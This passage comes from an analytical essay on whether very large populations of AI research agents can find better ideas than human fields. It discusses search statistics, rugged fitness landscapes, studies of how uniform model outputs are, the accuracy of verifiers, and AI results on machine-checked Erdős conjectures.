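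### When capacity limits the number of draws

In the earlier example, a human field could screen 20 million combinations a year, and a million AI researchers could screen about 530 billion. If each check counts as one draw from the distribution of idea quality, the typical best idea rises from 5.3 to 6.9 standard deviations above average when that distribution is normal. It rises from 16.8 to 27.0 scale units when the distribution is exponential, and becomes about 160 times better when it is Pareto with α = 2.

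A growing population doesn't restore Jones's result. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it could, the best draw from an exponential distribution would gain about 3.2 scale units every year, a shrinking percentage of the total. With a Pareto tail and α = 2, the best idea would become five times better every year. The number of possible recipes doesn't matter in either case, because the searchers can't check them all.

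These comparisons assume that people and AI researchers draw ideas from the same distribution, but small differences between their distributions can outweigh large differences in the number of draws. Suppose the values of ideas are normally distributed and the human field makes a million draws. If the average AI idea is one standard deviation worse than the average human idea, the AI population needs about 230 million draws to match the human field's best. If it is 2.3 standard deviations worse, the AI population needs about a trillion. If AI ideas are as good on average but vary only two-thirds as much, it needs about two trillion. If the average AI idea is one standard deviation better, it needs only a small fraction of the human field's draws.

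### Ideas that share ingredients

Ideas that share most of their ingredients usually have similar values, so they are not independent draws. This hurts a blind search, because a near-copy of a poor idea is probably poor too. If a trillion recipes came in blocks of a thousand near-copies, they would be equivalent to about a billion independent draws. The typical best from a normal distribution would then be 6.0 standard deviations above average instead of 7.0. Jones leaves such correlations to later work, but he expects his result to hold if they weaken quickly as recipes become less alike.

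Correlation can greatly help a guided search. Kauffman's rugged landscapes, also known as NK landscapes, can be used to work out when it does. The model uses a string of N on-off switches, one for each ingredient. Each switch contributes a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and the settings of k others, and the string's value is the average of these contributions. We write k instead of the usual K because K already stands for the number of draws.

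A landscape with N = 100 switches has about 10^30 possible strings, with an average value of about 0.5. If k is 0, a searcher can flip the switches one at a time and keep each change that helps. About half the flips help, so the climb takes about N/2 steps, as *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) notes. After about 100 tests, the searcher has the best possible string, which typically has a value of 0.67. A blind search reaches only about 0.59 with a million tests and about 0.63 with a trillion.

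If k is 99, flipping any switch replaces every contribution with a new random number, so neighbouring strings have unrelated values, as in the case of independent draws. A climb soon ends at a local peak, a string that no single flip can improve. According to *Fitness landscapes and evolution*, the expected value of such a peak is higher than the values of a share 1 − 1/N of all strings, where N is the number of switches. With 100 switches, that share is 99 percent, so a climb does about as well as taking the best of 100 strings drawn at random. The peak's expected value is about 0.57, compared with about 0.64 for the best of a million random draws.

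Between these extremes, more interaction creates more peaks but makes them lower. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that a larger k creates more conflicts, in which a setting that helps one switch harms another. When k is high, adding more switches also brings the peaks closer to the average, which Kauffman called a "complexity catastrophe". Searchers can sometimes escape a low peak by accepting a change that makes things worse for a while, such as rebuilding a working program to allow a better design.

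Guidance also depends on which switches interact. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that landscapes with the same k can differ in the number of peaks and the length of climbs. For example, 100 switches might form 20 groups of five, with interactions only inside each group. Each group has 32 settings, so a searcher could find the best string in 640 tests by solving the groups one at a time. This shortcut would not exist if the same number of interactions ran across the whole string. The paper also finds that, for many kinds of interaction, routes that climb all the way across the landscape to its highest peak disappear as the number of switches grows.

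*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) studies landscapes that combine a general slope with random variation. The slope affects the number of local peaks most when the random part has an upper limit. When the random part is heavy-tailed, an exceptional string can be far fitter than its neighbours anywhere on the landscape, and the slope is probably much less useful for finding it. Guided search may therefore help least in heavy-tailed fields, where extra draws are most valuable.

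Nobody has measured k for whole fields of research, and it probably varies widely even within one field. A small population that tests one change at a time can find ideas that a vast blind search would miss, provided interactions are few or fall into separate groups. The figures for independent draws are a better guide to the gain from trying more ideas when interactions are many and spread widely.

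### Evidence on the value of ideas

Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated the tail of innovation values from citations of European and US patents, owners' valuations of patents in the Netherlands and the UK, and Harvard University's licence revenues. The distributions looked roughly lognormal overall, but they concluded that the upper tails were heavier than a lognormal's. Estimates of α were about 0.7 for financial returns and between 3 and 5 for citations.

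These estimates imply very different gains from trying more ideas. Drawing a million times as many ideas from a Pareto distribution would improve the best one 16-fold with α = 5, 100-fold with α = 3, and about 370 million-fold with α = 0.7. An α of 0.7 can't hold over that whole range, because it would turn a patent worth a million dollars into one worth 370 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. The tail of financial returns must therefore become thinner at some point, though the data can't show where. Economists still disagree about whether the extreme tail of patent values is closer to Pareto or lognormal.

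Financial returns also reflect more than the quality of an idea. A slightly better drug may take most of the market from its rival, so a small technical advantage can bring a very large profit. Citations have a similar problem, since researchers are more likely to notice and cite work that others already cite. The heavy tail in these data is good evidence that a few ideas bring most of the rewards, but weaker evidence that those ideas are far better in themselves. Both measures also cover only patented ideas. If people dropped only the less valuable ideas, the upper tail would be unchanged, but they may also have dropped valuable ideas that they failed to recognise.

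The drug industry provides more direct evidence on recombination. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke 13,786 anti-allergic drugs down into their functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug acts in the body, and found 1,044 distinct groups. Of the new drugs that firms patented between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent combined known groups in a way new to the firm, 13 percent contained a group found in no earlier drug in the data, and the rest reused a combination the firm already had. Over the period, the share of new drugs containing a new group fell from 20 to 8 percent, but the total number of new drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year because firms produced more new combinations of known groups.

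Teng then fitted a growth model to the anti-allergic drug market. In this model, growth without recombination would fall by 80 percent in the short run and to zero in the long run, because new functional groups become ever harder to find. Recombination supplied most of the new drugs, but among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new group brought larger stock-market gains and more citations on average than recombinations did.

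Many combinations remain, since the 1,044 groups form about ten trillion different sets of five. Chemists could not make useful drugs from most of these sets, however. Teng also found that, among firms of similar size, those that had used 1 percent more functional groups patented about 0.9 percent more drugs over the next five years. Firm size made no clear difference once Teng accounted for the number of groups. This fits Jones's emphasis on ingredients, though more capable firms may simply have both used more groups and invented more drugs. Teng did not measure how much the best drug improves when firms test more candidates, so the study can't show how heavy the tail is.

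## Whether many copies of a model explore more widely than people

The third premise of the bounded-reach argument is that copies of one model explore the same parts of the space of ideas. If so, a million AI researchers make far fewer than a million independent attempts, and the calculations so far overestimate the gains from larger populations.

### Why copies overlap

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Copies of a model have had the same training, so given the same text, they assign the same probabilities to the next word. Two copies with the same instructions therefore differ only in their random picks.

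Models can strongly favor a few answers to an open-ended question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 percent of the 750 responses compared time to a river, and 18 percent used the next most common comparison, a sculptor.

Human researchers have studied, read and tried different things, so they approach the same problem from different starting points. Copies of a model can have different starting points too, because what a model is likely to write depends on its context, which includes its instructions and any papers and results it has been given. How much the copies' ideas overlap therefore depends on both the model and how people run it.

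### The effective number of searchers

Overlap lowers the effective number of searchers, which is how many independent searchers a population is worth. A common formula for the effective size of a group of N members is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two members' results. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that vote on an answer, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to AI models that judge answers. As N grows, the effective size levels off at 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, 20 agents count as about 10, a thousand count as 19.6, and a million count as just under 20.

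The formula by which a million AI researchers might be worth only 20 applies to averages, whereas a search keeps its best result and so needs only one success. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the effective size levels off because adding agents cancels out the errors they make separately, but not the errors they share.

Suppose the values of ideas are normally distributed, and the values of any two agents' ideas have a correlation of 0.05. The best of a million agents' ideas is then typically about 4.63 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.75 if the ideas were independent. The million agents do as well as about 550,000 independent searchers. Even with a correlation of 0.5, they would do as well as about 2,600, while the formula gives two. The formula is only an analogy for search, and it can greatly exaggerate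 how much similarity limits it.

### How quickly new ideas run out

Copies can also overlap by proposing exactly the same idea. If a model proposes idea i with probability p_i, the expected number of different ideas after N tries is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over all ideas.

If a model can propose 1,000 ideas, all equally likely, 1,000 tries produce about 632 different ones. If ten favourites instead take up 90 percent of the tries and the other 990 ideas share the rest equally, 1,000 tries produce only about 105. Without favourites, 110 tries would produce as many, so the effective number of searchers is about a ninth of the actual number. But 10,000 tries with the same favourites produce about 640 different ideas, and 100,000 produce practically all of them. A large enough population can therefore make up for the slowdown that favourites cause, but not for ideas that the model almost never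 proposes.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports this kind of slowdown in practice. The researchers had a language model propose ideas on a topic in batches and compared the ideas using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The embeddings of two texts with similar meanings have a cosine similarity close to 1. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of different ideas eventually levelled off.

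The method may exaggerate the slowdown. Each new idea is compared with a longer list of earlier ones, so it becomes more likely to pass the similarity threshold through a superficial resemblance to one of them. A comparison with people helps because the same problem would affect human ideas. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which each additional AI essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human essay, and the gap widened as the collections grew.

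Researchers disagree about whether repeated sampling can go beyond what a base model (a model before its later training) already contains. On one view, sampling only brings out ideas that already had some probability, and later training mostly makes these more likely. This is a weak limit in principle, since a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, including proofs that nobody has written. In practice, the limit depends on how small that probability is. The million agents in the earlier example, with about 530 billion tries a year, would probably find an idea that comes up once in 100 billion tries but almost certainly miss one that comes up once in a quadrillion.

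On the other view, a search can change these probabilities as it goes. An agent that has seen the result of an experiment has that result as context for its next idea, and a company can train later copies on the successes of earlier ones. An idea that was almost impossible at the start may then become fairly likely. Tests that repeatedly sample ideas without feedback can't measure the size of this effect.

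### Similarity within and between models

A population could include several models, but these may also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8.

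Responses from different models were almost as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

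Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell from their figures how much more repetitive the models are than people. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is also about time, which Schaeffer and colleagues found to be among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

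### AI ideas compared with published papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares AI research ideas with human ones directly. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas using five language models and five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work. Each idea started from five related papers in one of 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment or offshore wind power, across 12 fields. The simplest framework had the model produce an idea in a single step, while others had it revise its ideas or rank competing hypotheses in a tournament. All five frameworks prompted the model for novel ideas, and four let it search for more papers.

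| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5 percent | 36.5 percent |

Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For breadth, Tang and Yang compared the AI ideas with human papers from the same areas. For the other two measures, they compared them with later papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The AI ideas were less broad in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics, and stayed closer to the starting papers in all 12.

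The AI agents also produced a different kind of idea, mostly combining a known research question with a different method. Only 10.5 percent of their ideas raised a question that was absent from the starting papers, but 90.4 percent used a new method.

Breadth measures how spread out a set of ideas is, which is different from coverage. Imagine ideas as points along a 100-kilometre road. If a thousand people are spread evenly along it, the average distance between any two of them is about 33 kilometres. If a million agents are spread evenly along the first 92.5 kilometres, the average is about 31 kilometres. That is 7.5 percent less, the same gap in breadth that Tang and Yang found. The agents search their part of the road far more thoroughly than the people do, but they don't search the last 7.5 kilometres at all.

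The missing part could be much larger for real ideas, which can differ in many ways at once. If a set of ideas is 4 percent narrower along each of 100 independent dimensions, it fills only about 2 percent of the original volume. An average distance can't show how much of the idea space the agents left out, or whether that part was valuable.

The comparison of distances from the starting papers probably exaggerates the gap. Papers often cite work on different subjects, for instance when they borrow a statistical method, so some of the later human papers would be far from the starting papers anyway, whereas the agents had instructions to begin from all five. Distance also depended on the amount of searching. Ideas from the single-step framework, which had no search tool, had an average distance of 0.265, compared with 0.382 for those from Agent Laboratory, in which several agents search and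 discuss.

A narrower set of ideas can still contain good ones. Tang and Yang estimated the potential impact of each idea from the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. GPT-5.4, the only closed commercial model they tested, had the lowest breadth of the five (0.518), but its ideas scored about as high on potential impact as the later human papers (0.472 and 0.464). This is weak evidence of quality, because the measure has a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations of actual papers.

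### Whether agents arrive at the ideas people publish

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether AI agents propose the ideas that researchers later publish. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. They had the agents write research proposals, then compared these with the papers that people published in the first eight months of 2026. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and a standard population had 300.

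Citation matching measured how much the proposals and the papers cited the same earlier work. For idea matching, another model compared short summaries by problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Rarer matches counted for more. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to find the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26 percent of the human level on citation matching and about 18 percent on idea matching.

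Even the human level is low, because researchers mostly try not to repeat one another's work. The 2026 papers scored between 11 and 14 percent on idea matching, and the AI populations typically scored about 2 percent.

A population of 300 might score low simply because it is small, so Zhong and colleagues enlarged the populations of two models by 3.8 to 17 times, until they had as many proposals as there were human papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

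The agents matched human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. For example, one 2026 paper dealt with AI models that are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Fetching an expert from slower storage takes time, so the human researchers retrained the component that chooses between experts to make it reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was instead to predict which experts the model would need and fetch them in advance. Another proposal from the same AI model matched the human approach.

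Matching measures how much the agents agree with people, not how widely they search. A population that found better ideas than any human researcher had would score close to zero. The researchers could also read one another's new papers during 2026, while the agents had only the earlier literature. Models that matched more human ideas did not necessarily write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most of the six models, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

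These reviewers' ratings are better evidence of quality. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was smallest for presentation, at 58 against 62.5, and largest for expected success, at 50 against 71. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on expected success.

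The agents' proposals that matched no human paper averaged 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not good ideas that people had overlooked.

This conclusion applies to the average proposal, but how far a population can search depends on its best one. The review included only 48 unmatched proposals, so it had less than a 5 percent chance of including an idea that occurs once in a thousand. The reviewers may also have been influenced by their guesses about the source, since they labelled 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the human papers as AI-generated. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the reviewers were predicting whether they would work.

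### Human ideas that stay distant

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for new products under 50 dollars for college students. They measured the distance from each of 200 ideas by human students to the nearest idea produced by the language model GPT-4o. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell steadily from 0.546 to 0.478 and showed no sign of levelling off.

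The human idea that was hardest to match stayed much further away, and its distance from the nearest AI idea fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. If each further tenfold increase in the number of AI ideas reduced the average and largest distances by the same amounts as before, a million ideas would bring them down to about 0.27 and 0.56. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far, and some human ideas may remain out of reach for this model.

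But the ideas the AI missed tended to be less promising. In an earlier part of the study, potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. Ideas from GPT-4, an older model, were seven times as likely as human ideas to be in the top 10 percent. The further a human idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. The AI searched a narrower region than the students and found more of the best products there. This result fits the bounded-reach claim if reach means distance from familiar ideas, but counts against it if reach means value.

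The same result may not hold in research, where the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* preferred the human work. Products for students are much easier to imagine than new scientific methods, and the customers judged descriptions rather than finished products.

### When agents see each other's work

Running copies of a model separately, so that they can't influence one another, can make their ideas less varied. Terwiesch and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote many ideas in one session, where it could see its earlier ones, the average distance between ideas was 0.679. When each idea came from a separate session, the average was 0.452, compared with 0.773 for the students. The separate copies all had the same context and couldn't see which ideas the others had already proposed.

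Discussion can also reduce variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents discuss a topic and combine their thoughts into one research proposal. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics and estimated the effective number of different proposals, a count to which near-duplicates add little. This number rose only from about 3.1 for groups of three to about 3.3 for groups of seven, so the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

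The roles that Chen and colleagues gave the agents mattered more than group size. Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader produced the equivalent of 8.1 different proposals, while groups playing experts from different fields produced 4.7. The expert groups' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the limited variety more to how the agents interacted than to the models themselves, since agents in a discussion tend to agree with one another. They tested groups of up to seven, so we can infer little from their results about how a million agents split into many separate groups would behave.

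Agents can also use each other's work to avoid repetition. Zhong and colleagues tested this in automated research, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and as many proposals as there were human papers. They labelled each document with the task it worked on and the method it used, then counted the different pairs:

- Agents that chose their own topics used 710 pairs.
- Agents with assigned topics used 1,734.
- Agents that had assigned topics and could also read proposals from an earlier round used 3,441.
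- The human papers used 2,871.

The agents that could read earlier proposals thus used about 20 percent more combinations than the human researchers did. This is direct evidence that they searched more widely, at least in coverage. Many of their combinations also differed from the human ones, since they used only about half of the human combinations, with common ones weighted more heavily. Yet they matched hardly any more human ideas than the agents that chose their own topics. The study doesn't show whether any of the combinations people hadn't used were valuable, and it tested only one model in one area.

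### Whether better models would explore more widely

Most of the models in these studies were small or cheap. Four of the five models that Tang and Yang used had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zhong and colleagues used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which their developers built to be fast and inexpensive. So the results may underestimate what the best AI researchers could do.

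Better models may not produce more varied ideas. GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth in Tang and Yang's study. Chen and colleagues found that models with more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, produced a narrower range of proposals of about the same quality. In the product study, newer models were generally more varied than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, one of the newest, was the least varied and repeatedly proposed desk organisers. A stronger model could still find better ideas within a narrow range, because it may be better at judging them.

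### Ways to spread agents out

The simplest remedy is to assign each agent a different direction. In the earlier example with five billion pairs, an operator could give each of a million agents its own 5,000 pairs, so that no two agents would check the same pair, however similar they were. But the agents would still dismiss the same kinds of good ideas, because they have the same judgement.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents produced much more varied ideas when they were assigned topics. On their measure of idea diversity, the K2 Horizon model scored 49 percent in machine learning systems when its agents chose freely and 83 percent when they had assigned topics. Human papers scored 85 percent. The real gap between the model and people is probably wider, because there were 5,188 human papers and only 300 proposals, and a document in a larger collection is more likely to resemble another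 one.

Varying the context can also make a model's ideas more diverse. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and the average distance between its product ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Random design constraints, such as a product having to fold flat, raised it to 0.735. Random Shakespeare sonnets hardly changed it, so the variation probably has to be relevant to the task. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder reduced the distance to 0.575, because many of the bolder products involved scents.

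Prompts with stranger personas, including Martians, produced kinds of ideas that the students had rarely proposed, though these ideas still formed clusters. Such prompts could help a population reach unfamiliar ideas, but it would need many different prompts to search widely.

In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), a study of AI-generated art, a GPT model repeated concepts from its other runs 59 percent of the time when it chose from a supplied list, and 74 percent when it could use any concept. The researchers measured repetition somewhat differently in each case, but the result fits Goedecke's experience that models draw on a wider range of facts when someone supplies the categories.

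Mixing different models has had less consistent results. Terwiesch and colleagues combined product ideas from four companies' models and got an average distance of 0.763, not statistically distinguishable from the students' figure. In Tang and Yang's study of research ideas, however, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, only slightly above the 0.554 for AI ideas overall and below the 0.599 for human ideas.

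A search can also track which directions it has already tried. *AIM* describes a system that searches over ideas before searching over solutions. The system sorts ideas into clusters, ranks the clusters and the ideas within them, and decides for each test whether to pursue a promising direction or explore a neglected one. After each test, it checks that the program carried out the intended idea, so it doesn't credit the idea with a result that came from something else.

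In one round of a task about selecting training data, the system had 33 ideas in four clusters. It tested two ideas from the best cluster. The highly ranked one scored 0.119, while the low-ranked one scored 0.377, equalling the best result so far. If every copy had picked the top-ranked idea, the population would have missed the low-ranked one.

The paper also calculates how much coverage such a search needs. If a field has K distinct directions and G of them are competitive, a search has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a competitive one if it covers

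(K / G) × ln(1/δ)

different directions. When one direction in 20 is competitive, covering 14 gives an even chance of success and covering 46 gives a 90 percent chance. When only one in a million is competitive, a 90 percent chance takes about 2.3 million directions. An AI population could manage that where tests are cheap, provided that its members don't keep testing the same directions. The calculation assumes a blind search, so good judgement would reduce the number.

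On two groups of five programming and machine learning tasks, *AIM*'s average score was higher than the best rival system's, by 1.6 percentage points on one group and 4.9 on the other. Every system used the same language model, so the gains came from how *AIM* organised the search. On a task to speed up part of a language model, removing the component that sorts and ranks ideas lowered the score from 90.5 to 85.9.

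Searching over ideas first was not always better. On the data selection task, AdaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies its best program so far, scored 82.7 against *AIM*'s 61.8. The researchers suggest that refining one approach was more useful on this task than trying many different ones. Spreading agents out therefore helps most in fields that have many distinct approaches but few good ones. These experiments allowed at most 300 test runs per task, and nobody has yet shown that the same methods can keep a million agents from repeating one another.

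## How good combinations are told from bad ones

The fourth premise of the bounded-reach argument is that research depends mainly on choosing and testing ideas, so generating more of them helps little. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that searchers recognise a valuable idea when they see one. Real verifiers make mistakes, and when valuable ideas are very rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than valuable ideas.

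### Why rare ideas need accurate verifiers

Suppose one candidate idea in a million is good, and a judge passes 99 percent of good ideas and 1 percent of bad ones. Out of a million candidates, the judge will almost certainly pass the one good idea, but will also pass about 10,000 bad ones. An idea that passes therefore has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being good.

The general rule is

odds after judging = odds before judging × (share of good candidates passed / share of bad candidates passed),

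where the odds are the number of good candidates for each bad one. In the example the fraction is 99, so the judge improves the odds about a hundredfold.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. The million AI researchers in the earlier example could judge about 530 billion candidates a year and would pass about 525,000 good ones and 5.3 billion bad ones. If the field can fully test only 1,000 of those that pass each year, it will find a good idea about once every ten years. A population a thousand times larger would pass more candidates, but the same proportion would be good, so the field would still find a good idea about once every ten years.

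False negatives do less damage than false positives. If a judge passed only 10 percent of good candidates but no bad ones, the searchers would need about ten times as many candidates to find the same number of good ideas, and a large population could supply them. More candidates can't make up for false positives, because the number of bad ideas that pass grows as fast as the number of good ones. To end up with about one bad idea for each good one, the judge would have to pass only one bad candidate in a million.

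Several judges can achieve this together if they make different mistakes. A second judge of the same quality would leave about 100 bad ideas for each good one, and a third would reduce that to about one. A large population can provide extra judges as easily as extra ideas, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a tenth of the bad ideas that fool one copy would fool every copy, about 1,000 bad ideas would remain for each good one, however many copies judged them.

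### Solutions that a computer can score

Verification is easiest when a computer can score each candidate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions to problems of this kind. The user writes a program that measures how good a solution is. A language model then writes programs that produce solutions, and the scoring program rates the results. AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well and gives them to the language model as starting points for new variations. This cycle can run many times without a person reading any candidates.

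One of its results concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A good arrangement can be very hard to find, but a computer can check one by measuring the distances between the centres. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces the approach to FunSearch, an earlier system that evolved programs in a similar way and beat the best known results on a problem in combinatorics.

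In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on a large set of problems from several areas of mathematics. Preparing a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight.

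AlphaEvolve matched or beat the human record on 88 percent of the problems, but where it beat the record, the margin was small. Thin tails would produce such small gains, but the human records could also have been close to or at the best possible already.

People still chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and learned how to prompt the system. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a tool specifically for problems where the aim is to construct an object with good numerical properties. Most open problems in mathematics instead ask for a proof of a general statement, and a scoring program can't measure how close an argument is to a proof.

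Even for suitable problems, a reliable scoring program can be hard to write. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 50 open problems for which the research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned such programs. Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because the programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so some searches will fail however large they are.

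### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

Computers can check general proofs written in a suitable programming language, such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so apart from rare software bugs, it practically never accepts an invalid proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

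Each AI system had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The systems had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, it solved five conjectures:

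| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, on networks that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on which networks must contain every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
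| 571, on how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2^4. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

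The attempts at conjecture 126 also give some evidence about whether copies of a model repeat one another. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs of that conjecture contain three distinct arguments, and that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 also contain three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 seem to be essentially the same.

Writing proofs in Lean adds a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI system's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that the written version could cite. A system might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. The test would count this as a failure, so it may underestimate what the models can do, but it is very unlikely to credit them with a false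 proof.

### Wider search or a more able model

The Erdős results could come from a wider search or a better model, and the benchmark run suggests the better model. GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. If those models had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of eight failures would be 1 in 256.

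The extra attempts mattered more for the other three solutions. Conjectures 548 and 571 each took three attempts to produce one success. If the true chance of success is one in three, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 98 percent of the time. A population can thus reliably solve problems that a single agent solves only sometimes, without any agent becoming more able.

GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at the hardest problems, a set of 56 other conjectures, and solved none of them. If its average chance of success had been above about 1.7 percent, a run of failures that long would have been very unlikely. Much smaller chances remain possible, and a large population could exploit them by making many more attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a conjecture, a 90 percent chance of a solution would require about 23,000 attempts, which would cost about $7 million at $300 each. No one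 has yet run such an experiment on these conjectures.

Older evidence suggests that the gains from repeated attempts by a fixed set of models eventually level off. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined more than a hundred runs, 32 of them by GPT-5, on difficult problems with known answers. Epoch concluded that another hundred tries would not let GPT-5 solve many more problems, and that the share solved by all the models together would probably level off below 70 percent. The estimate applied to the models of that time.

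Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the new solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

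Three hours is very little time for a problem that has been open for decades, so most of these successes probably owe more to the model's ability than to very many attempts at each problem. The search was still wide, because it covered 4,000 problems, and a human field could have worked seriously on only some of them in the same time. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced publishable claims on about 9 percent of the problems.

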